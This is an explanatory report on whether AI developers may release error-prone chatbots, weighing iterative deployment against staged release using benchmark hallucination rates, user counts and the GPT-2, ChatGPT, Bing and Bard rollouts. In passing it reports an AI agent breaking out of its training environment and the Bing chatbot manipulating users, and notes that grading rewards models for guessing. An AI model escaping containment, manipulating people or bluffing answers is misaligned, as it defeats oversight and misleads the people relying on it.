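# Releasing AI systems that still make errors: how the number of users affects what is permissible

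## What early errors are and how many people meet them

Companies release artificial intelligence (AI) systems that still make mistakes. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users still states some things that are false, and some of its answers treat people worse because of their sex, race or religion. The developer knows this at release and expects to find the mistakes in use and correct them in later versions. It is a question in the ethics of technology whether a developer may do this, and whether the answer changes when the audience grows from a thousand testers to a billion people. Discussion of it draws on older debates about medical trials, product safety and the risks that people may impose on one another.

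In this report, an early error is a false or discriminatory output from a system that people begin to use while its developer is still correcting it.

### A false answer and a discriminatory one

Court cases provide the clearest examples of false answers. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reports a US sanctions order of more than $110,000 against attorneys who had submitted 15 nonexistent cases and eight fabricated quotations. An invented citation usually names two parties, a court and a year, just as a real one does, so a reader who does not look it up has no reason to doubt it. Voss also reports that by June 2026 a public tracker had identified 1,598 US court cases involving citations made up by AI, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. The tracker includes only cases where someone caught the error, and its count does not show whether the systems got worse or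 more lawyers were using them.

The attorneys could have checked. In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, a study of incidents for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Hoffmann (2025) separates "AI failures" (harm from errors, malfunctions or bias) from failures of human oversight, and notes that the two often occur together.

A discriminatory output treats people worse because of the group they belong to. Hoffmann describes how people who searched Google's image search for "Jewish baby stroller" got pictures of portable ovens on wheels at the top of their results. Antisemitic groups had attached those words to the pictures, and the search algorithm matched the query to the words beside the image. Hoffmann classes this as misuse because somebody intended the harm, so it is a borderline case of an early error. In the central cases, nobody intends harm. For example,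 an employer might give a chatbot two résumés that differ only in the applicant's name, and the chatbot might give a lower rank to the one with a name common in an ethnic minority. The applicant may never learn that this happened.

That applicant is a bystander, meaning a person harmed by a system's output who did not choose to use the system. So is a client whose attorney cites invented cases in a court filing. Hoffmann distinguishes the developer of a system from its deployer and its users, and bystanders are none of these. If OpenAI builds a customer-service chatbot for an insurance company, OpenAI is the developer, the insurer is the deployer and the insurer's customers are the users.

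### Why the errors occur and why testing misses some

A language model, the part of a chatbot that writes the answers, learns from a very large body of text to predict which word is likely to come next. It writes an answer by repeating that prediction, one word or piece of a word at a time. The likely continuation is usually true when the training text contains the fact many times. If the fact is rare or absent, the model still produces a likely continuation that reads just as smoothly, such as a date in about the right decade or a case name that resembles other case names.

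Developers then train the model further, and they can teach it to admit ignorance. Much depends on how they grade its answers. Suppose a model's guess has a one-in-ten chance of being right. If a right answer earns a point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn zero, guessing earns 0.1 points on average and is the better policy. If a wrong answer loses a point, guessing loses 0.8 points on average, so declining is better. Artificial Analysis (2025), an independent firm that tests AI models, argued that every major test had helped perpetuate the problem, because grading without a penalty for wrong answers gives models, and the laboratories that train them, an incentive to attempt every question.

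Discriminatory outputs come from the same training text. If the text mostly portrays a group negatively, or rarely mentions it, the next words the model predicts will do the same. Catapang (2026), in *Building the Ethical AI Framework of the Future*, writes that web text overrepresents English and Western material, and that models inherit and often amplify the biases in their training data. Later training adds the judgments of the people who rate the model's answers, which people from other cultures may not share. Catapang draws these points from earlier literature and does not test them.

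Testing before release catches many faults but not all of them, mostly because a test covers far fewer answers than the public will receive. If a fault appears once in a million answers, a test of 10,000 questions has about a 1% chance of finding it, but a service that gives a billion answers a day will produce it about a thousand times a day. The public also asks things that no tester thought to ask, in phrasings and languages that no tester tried, and Catapang adds that large models can behave in ways their developers did not anticipate. A biased ranking is even harder to spot, because it can look reasonable until someone compares it with the ranking that an otherwise identical person received.

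### How a system reaches its audience

"Release" covers several quite different acts. The table lists the usual forms, roughly from the smallest audience to the largest.

| Form of release | Who meets the system | How they come to it |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The developer's own employees | Through their work |
| Invited testers | Outsiders whom the developer picks | They accept an invitation |
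| Waitlist | People who sign up and wait for a place | They ask for it |
| Research preview or beta | Anyone who opts in to a version labeled unfinished | They choose it, with a warning |
| Percentage of users | A share of an existing product's users | It appears, often without notice |
| General availability | Anyone who opens an account or pays | They choose it |
| Default in an existing product | Everyone who already uses the product | It appears |

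Google announced its Gemini 4 Carbon model in October 2026 and at first gave access only to invited users. Levytam (2026) reports in *Google Unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, Tops AI Intelligence Ranking* that these users were cyber defenders, people who protect computer systems against attack.

The labels are a poor guide to how many people use a system. OpenAI opened ChatGPT in 2022 as a "research preview", and anyone with an account could use it. One percent of a product's billion users is ten million people, far more than most waitlists admit. The meaning of "choose" also varies somewhat between rows. Someone who signs up for a generally available chatbot chooses the product, but does not choose the new model when the developer later replaces the one behind it. Someone who searches the web and finds an AI-written summary above the links has not chosen the summary, and so is somewhere between a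 user and a bystander.

### Present audiences

The AI products and features with the most users today are those that are generally available or on by default. ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users by early December 2026, up from 900 million in February, and over 100 million of them were paying, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese report that relays Bloomberg. Google's Gemini app has passed a billion monthly users, according to Rijo (2026), *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, which cites Google's parent company, Alphabet. AI Overviews, the summaries that Google places in its search results, have a larger audience than either. Google put it at more than 2.5 billion monthly users in June 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Google's AI Overviews Exceed 2.5 Billion Monthly Search Users*.

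All of these are the companies' own counts, and they are not directly comparable. A person who opens an app once a month counts toward a monthly total but is missing from most weekly ones. A headcount also leaves out how much each person uses the system. Exposure includes both, multiplying the number of people who see a system's outputs by how often they see them. If a thousand testers each ask ten questions a week, exposure is 10,000 answers a week. If ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users each asked ten, it would be 12 billion. If one answer in 10,000 were wrong in both groups, the testers would meet one error a week and the public 1.2 million. The number of questions and the error rate are hypothetical, but the ratio between the audiences is real.

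### Present error levels

An error rate is the share of outputs that are wrong. It means little unless we know which questions the model was asked, as recent figures for leading models show.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests factual recall in business, law, health, software engineering, the sciences and the humanities. Models answer its 3,000 questions in their own words and without tools such as web search, according to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking*. They may also decline to answer. The firm publishes a "hallucination rate" for each model, and these rates varied widely in autumn 2026. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports rates of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at its maximum effort setting and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), which the firm published a few weeks earlier, reports 50%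 for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's older GPT-6 Astra, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

A rate of 59% does not mean that 59% of the model's answers are wrong. The formula is

hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions declined).

The hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer, rather than declining or giving a partly right one, when it fails to answer correctly. Multiplying this rate by the share of questions the model did not answer correctly gives the share of all questions it got wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 11%, so it got 11% of the remaining 42% wrong, or a little under 5% of all questions.

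The firm's net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. It allows the same calculation for models where one of the other figures is missing. In the table, "about" marks a number calculated from the published ones.

| Model and effort setting | Correct, of all questions | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48% | 4% | about 2% |
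| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | 11% | about 5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (maximum) | 79% | about 57% | about 12% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (maximum) | about 65% | 50% | about 17% |

Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model, has a higher hallucination rate than Opus 5.5 but gives fewer wrong answers, because it leaves fewer questions without a correct answer. It gives more than twice as many wrong answers as Carbon but far more right ones. Whether Fable 5.2 or Carbon is safer to release to the public depends on what people do with a wrong answer and how much they lose when the system declines to answer. GPT-6.2 Astra is second to Fable 5.2 in accuracy, so more than 12% of its answers over the whole set must have been wrong.

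Carbon's 4.2% hallucination rate covers only the questions it did not answer correctly, so Voss makes an easy mistake in writing that the model "hallucinates 4.2% of the time". Carbon answered at least 45% of the questions correctly, which means it gave wrong answers to at most about 2.3% of the whole test.

None of these percentages can be applied directly to everyday use. Artificial Analysis made the test deliberately hard by removing questions that had become too easy when it revised the set in October 2026, and the test forbids web search, which many chatbots can use. A developer's own figures can also be very different. Artificial Analysis measured a hallucination rate of 50% for GPT-6 Astra, while OpenAI's launch announcement first gave 4.2% and then, within about three hours, 2%. Fortune (2026) found the change by comparing archived copies of the page. OpenAI said it had made fixes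 so that the numbers were its best estimate.

The test does not cover discriminatory outputs. The AI Incident Database, a nonprofit record of harm from AI, had collected more than 1,200 incidents of harm or near misses by October 2025, but Hoffmann cautions that it depends on journalists and so overrepresents whatever attracts attention. The database is good evidence that discriminatory outputs happen, but it cannot be used to estimate how often.

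### Three questions and four positions

Whether a release is morally permissible depends on whether the developer wrongs anyone by it. Whether it is wise for the company depends on revenue, reputation and what competitors will do in the meantime, and whether it is lawful depends on the country and the year. People often answer one of these questions and think they have answered another. In the case of the invented precedents, the court punished the attorneys but did not decide whether the developer was wrong to release a system that invents precedents. Even if the developer acted within the law, it might still have wronged the attorneys' client.

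Answering the moral question also requires comparing the release with a baseline, which is what people would have relied on if the developer had not released the system. This baseline, which also contains errors, is a legal database for the attorneys and a page of links for someone searching the web.

Four positions on permissibility recur in the debate:

- A developer may release a system early and correct it in use, a policy known as iterative deployment, because real use reveals faults that testing does not.
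- A developer should enlarge the audience in steps and decide before each one whether the evidence so far justifies going on, which is called staged release.
- A release from which the developer means to learn is an experiment on the people who use the system, and the developer owes them protections like those that medical researchers owe their subjects.
- A release is permissible if people end up with fewer or less serious errors than the baseline would have given them.

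## The case for releasing early and correcting errors in use

OpenAI is the best-known defender of iterative deployment. In OpenAI's *Ten years* (2025), its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the policy "one of our best decisions ever". He added that it was controversial at first but had since become the industry standard. The company has restated its argument several times since 2022, and the versions differ on how many people should use a system early.

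### OpenAI's argument

The argument begins with the limits of testing, since no team can foresee everything people will ask. OpenAI concedes in *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab", however much research and testing it does.

If that is right, some faults will appear only in use, so a developer who wants to find them has to let people use the system. OpenAI adds that it keeps control while doing this, because people reach its strongest models through its own products or through an API, which lets other companies build the models into their software. In both cases OpenAI can watch for misuse and act on it.

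In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, from early 2023, OpenAI also argues that society needs time to prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. A developer that worked in private until it had such a system would have "one shot to get it right". Releasing weaker versions along the way would let people find out what goes wrong, and let governments write rules, "while the stakes are relatively low".

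Finally, the lessons from early release should make the next system safer. In its 2025 statement *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI explains that it once expected AGI to arrive as a sudden jump. It now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, and thinks the way to make each one safe is to learn from the one before. On this view, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". A developer that holds back a weak system loses revenue and will also release its stronger successor without having learned anything from the public's use of the weak one.

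### What OpenAI learned only from use

The main evidence is in OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), which covers the period after June 2020, when the company first gave outside developers and researchers access to its API.

Before then, OpenAI had worried most about influence operations, in which someone uses a model to produce political disinformation. It built its rules and its misuse detection around that danger and a few others, such as malware. It later stopped hundreds of actors who were misusing GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including spam for dubious medical products and the roleplaying of racist fantasies, which had been less prominent in its risk assessments.

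OpenAI capped the length of GPT-3's answers as a safeguard, because people running past influence operations had written long misleading texts by hand. A pilot study then showed that the caps had little effect on how often users broke the rules. The company came to think that short posts drawing attention to misleading content might be the greater risk.

OpenAI also found that academic tests often did not reflect the risks it saw in practice. Some were too narrow, such as those measuring only gender bias about occupations, while others put every kind of harm under "toxicity". Some used multiple-choice questions, although real users ask for free text. The company therefore built its own measures and used them to improve its training data.

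In these cases, use did reveal problems that tests had missed. But most of them involve people who meant to do harm, and only the lesson about tests applies directly to early errors. Better evidence on false answers comes from 2023, when OpenAI said that ChatGPT answers users had flagged as incorrect were a main source of data for making GPT-4 more accurate. It reported that GPT-4 was 40% more likely than GPT-3.5 to produce factual content. The two models also differed in other ways, so we can't tell from this figure how much the flags contributed.

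OpenAI also did much of the learning it described in 2022 with a limited audience. GPT-3 and its successor InstructGPT began as private betas, and the company tested long answers with a small number of customers. It ended the API waitlist after becoming more confident that it could detect and respond to misuse. Its stated aim was to learn as much as possible "at small scale" before larger launches. It also noted that other developers need not copy its approach, and that some models would benefit more from study before release. This is good evidence for giving some outsiders early access, but it doesn't establish how many should have it.

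### What has to be true for the argument to work

The argument depends on four premises: that someone will notice the errors, that the developer will correct them, that early systems are weak enough for their errors to be tolerable in the meantime, and that waiting has drawbacks.

Users can report only the errors they recognize. A pharmacist may catch a wrong dose, but a patient who asks because they don't know the dose probably won't. A job applicant whom a chatbot ranks lower because of their name never sees the ranking. In 2022 OpenAI asked what kinds of incidents it might still be failing to detect, and said its internal studies of social impact had often raised more questions than answers.

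A developer can correct errors after release only if it is willing to act and still controls the system. OpenAI admitted that it had been slower to deal with some misuse where it had no clear policy. Control depends on how the model is released. A developer that runs the model itself can roll back an update by restoring the previous version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in April 2025. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, cannot recall the copies that people have downloaded. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, therefore thinks a developer can responsibly be far more aggressive with closed iterative deployment than with open. Even a fast correction protects only people who have not yet met the error, and comes too late for someone who has already acted on the answer.

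The clearest harm from delaying a release is that people would go without help the system could give them. Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023), in *Democratising AI*, mention medical advice for people who cannot easily get it because of money or distance, and help with formal letters for people with little education. A delay can still be justified. OpenAI spent more than six months making GPT-4 safer before releasing it, and wrote in 2023 that later systems might need longer. How much people lose from a delay depends on what they have without the system, just as the case for putting self-driving cars on the road early depends on how often human drivers crash.

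OpenAI's claim about the next system also requires successive systems to be similar enough for the lessons to carry over. Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, doubts this. He told Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*, that iterative deployment works best when a developer releases often and changes little each time, and that some of OpenAI's systems could differ significantly from earlier ones. Mowshowitz supports the policy for current systems but expects sudden changes, after which old precautions may stop working. He thinks a developer must also use what it learns to decide when to stop. OpenAI partly agrees that lessons may not carry over, since its 2025 statement describes insights from earlier models as useful but not definitive for future ones.

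The objection is weaker for early errors than for new dangers. Invented citations and biased rankings both come from how language models learn, so a developer can expect the next model to produce some of them too. The developer may still be wrong about which ones and how often.

### Power and audience

The argument for early release assumes that early systems are weak, meaning that neither the system itself nor someone using it could do much damage. This is why OpenAI wrote of releasing "less powerful versions" first. Power in this sense does not depend on the number of users. Suppose a weak chatbot states the wrong maximum dose for a common painkiller. It is no more powerful with a billion users than with a thousand, but if people ask about the dose equally often, a million times as many will read the wrong answer.

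The need to learn from use justifies a larger audience only up to a point. Suppose again that each user asks ten questions a week, and that a fault appears once in a million answers. A thousand testers would encounter the fault about once in two years, so the developer would almost certainly miss it. A million users would encounter it ten times a week, which gives the developer a fair chance of finding it. ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users would encounter it 12,000 times a week. Going from a million users to a billion does reveal rarer faults and bring in questions in languages that the first million did not speak, but for a fault the developer could already have found, it mostly increases the number of people who receive the error.

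An argument can justify releasing a system to some people without justifying its release to everyone. In OpenAI's case for early release, only the benefits to users and society's need to adapt favor a very large audience. A school, for example, can't adjust to a tool that only testers have. But the benefits have to be weighed against errors, which also increase with the number of users, and some errors affect bystanders who get none of the benefits.

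In *AI progress and recommendations* (November 2025), OpenAI moves quickly from how powerful AI is to how widely it should be used. It writes that AI at around the capability of that time "should diffuse everywhere", with minimal additional regulation for almost all uses. This follows fairly easily if the only worry is what a powerful system might do. But to answer worries about ordinary errors, OpenAI would also have to show that people are better off with the system than without it, and that those who bear its errors have no strong complaint.

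OpenAI's descriptions of the policy have shifted from gradually adding users to gradually increasing capability. In 2022 it listed "starting with a small user base" among its methods, and in 2023 it spoke of releasing to "a steadily broadening group of people". In its 2025 statement, it described giving the world a somewhat better system each time. Nolan points out that OpenAI did not mention staged deployment in that statement.

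In its 2025 statement, OpenAI treats release to a small audience as an exception. It writes that a model's risks may one day become unacceptable even relative to its benefits. It would then probably test the model in secure settings, and might deploy it only in constrained environments, limit it to trusted users, or release things the AI has made instead of the AI itself. OpenAI presents these measures as a response to increasing risk from stronger models, so a weak model that is often wrong would probably not trigger them, although the wording does not rule it out.

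### GPT-2 and the burden of proof

In 2019 OpenAI at first withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared misuse. In its 2025 statement, the company attributed that decision to its earlier belief that AGI would arrive in a sudden jump, which had led it to treat systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power".

In March 2025, Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, praised most of the new statement but publicly accused the company of rewriting history. He had taken part in the discussions about GPT-2 and is the first author of OpenAI's 2022 post on what it had learned from deployment. He said the company had released GPT-2 in steps and shared lessons at each one, so the release was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment. He added that none of that caution depended on expecting a sudden jump.

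Altman has since come close to agreeing about the history. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) says that the worry about GPT-2 led OpenAI to discover iterative deployment, which makes the episode the origin of the policy rather than a departure from it. The 2025 statement has also changed. The version Mowshowitz quoted described OpenAI as not releasing GPT-2, and the current version says it "initially" did not.

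Altman still calls the worry "misplaced", but qualifies this with "in retrospect". GPT-2 turned out to be harmless, but that is a poor reason to think the caution was a mistake. If a developer does not know whether a model is dangerous, and can find out by going slowly without losing much, then going slowly may be right even if the model turns out not to be dangerous. Mowshowitz makes much the same point when he says that the purpose of iterative deployment is to test whether a model is harmless while the developer can still turn it off.

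Brundage's more important complaint was that OpenAI was setting up a burden of proof under which "you need overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers to act on them", and the company otherwise keeps shipping. He called this a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI. OpenAI did not respond to Nolan's request for comment.

Who bears the burden of proof matters because evidence before a release is usually incomplete. Suppose testers find no serious bias in a chatbot but have tried only a few languages. The company releases the chatbot if those who urge delay must show that it is harmful, but tests more languages first if the company must show that it is safe.

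Supporters of iterative deployment say that some harms become visible only in use, so they can't demand that critics produce evidence of those harms before release. Critics, in turn, can't demand that developers prove a system has no faults, because if testing can never reveal every fault, nothing could ever be released. A workable rule would require developers to provide some evidence short of proof, and it seems reasonable to require more when they want to reach more people.

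Brundage's reading of the 2025 statement is somewhat one-sided. In the same statement, OpenAI writes that the best time to act is before risks fully materialize, and that it aims to start early on risks that are not yet causing harm. Altman goes further in his 2026 principles, promising "erring on the side of caution in the face of uncertainty" and relaxing constraints as evidence comes in. Taken literally, that puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to relax the constraints. Neither text specifies how much evidence is enough, so outsiders can't easily check whether the company has kept these commitments.

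### Developers' policies in 2026

Other developers now accept that testing has limits. xAI (2026) writes in its safety framework that it is difficult to anticipate all the ways the public might use its models. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) commits the company to deploying models only when they meet its standards. Meta also monitors live traffic after release because, it writes, "no evaluation is exhaustive".

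Developers who have become more cautious about releases this year have mostly done so because of how powerful their models are. In April 2026 Anthropic decided against general release of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. Through a program called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to large technology companies and more than 40 other organizations so that they could secure their software. The programmer Simon Willison quotes the company's plan to test and improve new safeguards on a less risky model before offering Mythos-class models widely, which amounts to iterative deployment of the safeguards. Less than three months later the company released Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model with protections against misuse in hacking and biology, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

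In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wants developers to slow down but rejects a pause in AI development as infeasible and undesirable. He proposes laws requiring risk assessments, testing and audits.

OpenAI has proposed moving the burden of proof furthest. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Before passing each limit, a developer would have to show that its safeguards are sufficient. The proposal does not specify where the first limit should be or who would check compliance. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI also said that an AI agent had broken out of its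 closed training environment and that the company responded in September by temporarily stopping the training and testing of its strongest models. In a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, the education technologist Stephen Downes (2026) dismissed the proposal as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

If developers adopted the proposal, Brundage's complaint would be much weaker for the most powerful systems. The proposal would change nothing for a chatbot below the threshold, no matter how many people used it or how often it was wrong.

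Google comes closest to tying caution to the audience. In its *Progress Report* (February 2026), the company says it expands models and products around the world in phases to allow enough time for safety work on different languages and regions. It also considers broad access part of acting responsibly, so by its own standard it needs to justify delays too.

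## The case for enlarging the audience in steps

The need to learn from use can justify giving an unfinished system to some people, but it doesn't determine how many. Supporters of staged release argue that a developer may release a system to as many people as the evidence about its errors supports, and that each larger audience requires more evidence. The philosopher Ibo van de Poel similarly makes gradual scaling-up a condition of acceptable experiments with new technology.

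One reason to require more evidence for a larger audience is that more users produce more errors at the same error rate. Suppose a developer will accept ten dangerously wrong medical answers a week, and each user asks ten medical questions a week. With a thousand users, the system can give one such answer in a thousand and stay within the limit. With a million users, the rate must be no higher than one in a million, and with a billion users, one in a billion. A thousand testers would take about two years to ask a million questions, so they can't show that the rate is that low.

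The developer's estimate of the error rate may be wrong, and if it is, fewer people will suffer for the mistake when fewer are using the system. This is a reason to enlarge the audience in steps, even for people who reject a fixed weekly limit because each user's risk is the same however many others there are.

### How the steps work

The developer of a chatbot that answers questions about medicines might begin with a thousand users and pay pharmacists to grade a random sample of its answers, because users would not report errors they didn't notice.

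Before this trial starts, the developer should write down what result would justify expanding to, say, 50,000 users. A developer that waits until afterwards will be tempted to decide that whatever it found is good enough. For the same reason, the head of the team that wants to launch should not make that decision. The developer should also decide beforehand what would make it stop. One confirmed answer that could have killed someone might be enough reason to return to the smaller audience or restore the previous version.

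Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, defines staged release as release in stages over a predetermined period. Developers use the time between stages to watch for malicious use and study possible harms. She notes that this time has no standard length, and that serious research on social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years. A timetable gives researchers time to work, but if three months pass and nobody has measured anything, the developer has no better reason to enlarge the audience than it had at the start.

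Enlarging the audience in steps also requires control over who has the system. Stability AI first ran its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on its own servers before publishing the weights, but Solaiman reports that the weights leaked 12 days later. The company could then no longer control who had the system.

### GPT-2's four sizes

The best-known staged release is that of GPT-2. In February 2019, OpenAI published a much smaller version of the model and withheld the full one, fearing that people could use it for fake news, impersonation, spam and abuse, according to its *Better language models and their implications* (2019). Three larger versions followed over the next nine months. Larger versions wrote more coherent text. The sizes below are in parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

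| Month in 2019 | Parameters | OpenAI's main grounds for the step |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Much weaker than the full model |
| May | 355 million | Lower risk of misuse than the full model, and many others could already train something similar |
| August | 774 million | Little evidence of misuse, useful applications, and work with outside researchers |
| November | 1.5 billion | No strong evidence of misuse, and text only slightly more convincing than the previous version's |

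These steps changed the strength of the model more than the size of the audience. Anyone could download the smallest version from the first day, in February. OpenAI did share the two largest versions with a narrower group first, made up of partners in AI and security. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes work with four research organizations. For example, Cornell University studied whether people believed the model's text, and the University of Oregon studied the model's biases. Under the standard agreement, partners reported to OpenAI every four weeks and submitted papers for a safety review 30 days before sending them to a publisher.

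OpenAI also watched online forums for signs of misuse. It found people discussing misuse, but few had plans and none seemed able to carry them out. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring reveals little about skilled groups, such as those working for governments.

OpenAI's staged release included measurements and a loose condition for stopping. When it published the third version, OpenAI said that a partner's findings, or malicious use of that version, could change its plan to release the full one, but it did not say how much misuse would be too much. It also said that a working detector of machine-written text would probably need to be at least 99.9% accurate. By November its own detector caught about 95% of the full model's text. OpenAI called that too low for the detector to be used alone, but released the model anyway. That may have been reasonable, since other developers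 had released larger models by then, but an outsider could not have worked out from OpenAI's earlier statements what evidence would be enough. OpenAI was also the only judge, and it could not take back versions that people had already downloaded.

According to MIT Technology Review, some researchers thought OpenAI's February decision was a smart precaution and others thought it was a publicity stunt, and OpenAI adopted the term "staged release" only in May, when it revised its stance.

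Ordinary errors had little to do with OpenAI's decision to hold GPT-2 back. Its first announcement mentioned that the model sometimes described fires burning under water, and that even on familiar topics only about half its samples were reasonable, but OpenAI did not give these errors as a reason to delay release. It took bias more seriously, listing biased language among the things people might use the model to produce at scale. Yet when it released the full version, it had only tested in-house for some gender, racial and religious biases, and it said these tests were "not comprehensive".

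### From trusted testers to everyone who searches

Google came closer to staging a release to guard against early errors, because it limited the audience, narrowed the topics and collected reports of false answers at the same time. After a year of internal testing, the company began offering its chatbot model LaMDA to people in New Zealand who registered their interest. Google (2022) describes an app with three narrow demonstrations, one of them limited to conversations about dogs. Google had asked specialists to attack the model, and they had found that it could stereotype people by gender or cultural background. The company warned that filters had reduced this risk but not eliminated it. Users could mark each reply as nice, offensive, off topic or untrue.

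In November 2022 Zoubin Ghahramani, a vice president of research at Google, explained the company's caution by telling the Associated Press that Google had a stake in the quality of information and would not yet let people produce material "en masse without any controls" (O'Brien, 2023, *Google's scramble to catch up to ChatGPT may be the tech battle*). Fortune (2023) reported that many observers, including Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, instead thought Google moved more slowly than OpenAI because a setback would do more damage to its reputation.

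A company's reputation is a rough guide to the harm it might do. Google had a large reputation to lose, and its errors could reach billions of people. But a little-known company whose chatbot has a million users can mislead as many people as Google can with the same number, and it has less reputation to lose. A Google employee quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT* (2023) complained that people saw OpenAI as having "fewer sins to pay for" and let it get away with more.

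Four weeks after Ghahramani's interview, OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public. OpenAI (2022) warned that the chatbot sometimes wrote "plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers" and could behave in biased ways, and asked users to report problems. It presented the launch as the latest step in a series, using lessons from GPT-3 and Codex, an earlier model for writing code. But the earlier steps involved different models and far fewer people.

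OpenAI also did not choose how large the new audience would be. Willison (2023) quotes an account in which staff bet on the number of users in the first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but ChatGPT had a million users within five days. According to the same account, many employees, including some who worked on safety, did not know it had launched. A waitlist would have let the company stop at 100,000 users and look at what had gone wrong.

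Microsoft did use a waitlist for its new Bing search engine, which included a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology. In February 2023 it opened a "limited preview" and said it would extend this to millions of people within weeks. The chatbot soon compared one reporter to Hitler and urged another to leave his wife. According to GeekWire, Microsoft found that trouble tended to arise in conversations of 15 or more questions. It restricted the length of conversations, and later that month it set the limit at six turns and said it intended to raise it. Microsoft had found a fault while the audience was limited and restricted the use that produced it, much as the theory recommends. In May Microsoft (2023) called this real-world testing critical to offering Bing to more people.

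Google followed in March with Bard, a chatbot based on LaMDA. Google first gave access to hand-picked "trusted testers", then opened a waitlist in the United States and Britain, and kept Bard on a separate site from its search engine. Liedtke (2023), in *Google just opened up a waitlist for its 'Bard' chatbot*, notes that Google did not disclose how many people it would admit. Bard had already made a mistake in a promotional demonstration, which contributed to a one-day fall of nearly 8% in the share price of Google's parent company.

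In *Try Bard and share your feedback*, Hsiao and Collins (2023) introduced Google's Bard as an "early experiment" and showed it getting the scientific name of a houseplant wrong. They promised to add countries and languages over time, but named no result that Bard would have to achieve first. Without such a condition, a staged release is hard to distinguish from a gradual one. A company may also run a waitlist because it is short of computing power or because scarcity attracts attention.

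Hsiao and Collins also said that language models would become a larger part of Google's search engine. The summaries that became AI Overviews began in May 2023 as a trial for people who signed up. A year later, Google made them a default feature for users in the United States, so they also reached people who had not signed up and had only searched the web. Within days of that change, people were sharing a summary that recommended glue for keeping cheese on pizza. Experts still disagree about how much a limited trial can reveal.

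### Restrictions for misuse, labels for errors

Developers who restrict the audience for a new model usually do so because they fear misuse. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations in April 2026 because of the model's hacking abilities, and Google offered Gemini 4 Carbon first to people who defend computer systems. To address ordinary errors, developers have mostly relied on labels. OpenAI called ChatGPT a research preview, and Google told Bard's users in a pop-up that Bard was an experiment and would not always get everything right. The LaMDA trial and the limits on Bing are partial exceptions.

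Guidance for the industry does not tie release to the number of users either. Partnership on AI is a nonprofit that brings together companies, researchers and civil society groups. In Partnership on AI's *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, a developer first says how capable its model is and then chooses one of four types of release:

- *Closed development* covers internal use and tightly restricted outside testing, before any release to the public.
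- A *research release* demonstrates an idea, and the model would need much more work before anyone could use it commercially.
- With *restricted API and hosted access*, people use the model through a service, where the developer can limit and monitor what they do.
- With *open access*, anyone can obtain the weights.

Under Partnership on AI's guidance, a developer releasing a model in phases picks the release type that fits its current phase and returns to the guidance as its plans progress. It should also renew its safety processes when an update greatly expands what the model can do. Even for narrow models with little potential for harm, Partnership on AI asks developers to set rules for staged rollouts and for deciding when not to release at all. They should test for unfairness and harmful outputs before release and adapt their plans to the results. If the release is open, they should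 build in safety features that users can't easily remove, because the developer can't shut down systems that others build with the weights.

This covers early errors, but the number of users does not affect which release type applies. A chatbot with a thousand invited customers and one with a billion users both count as hosted access, so a developer could expand from the first audience to the second without changing release type. ChatGPT would probably have counted as hosted access too, despite its "research preview" label, since Partnership on AI reserves the research category for models of limited use.

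There are good reasons to treat misuse more strictly than errors. One person with a powerful hacking tool could shut down a hospital, whereas most wrong answers waste a little of the user's time. A warning can also prompt an honest user to check an answer, but it won't stop someone who wants to cause harm.

Limiting the number of users protects more dependably against errors than against misuse. If a developer admits one person in a hundred at random, it prevents about 99% of the wrong answers, but it may still have admitted a criminal who could do serious harm. Developers who fear misuse therefore choose their first users by trustworthiness, whereas admitting fewer people reduces the number of wrong answers even without such selection.

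Labels also help least where errors are most serious. A patient who reads that a chatbot can be wrong still doesn't know whether the dose it recommended is wrong. A job applicant whom an employer's chatbot has ranked too low never sees the label. The wording is usually the same whether the system errs once in ten answers or once in a million.

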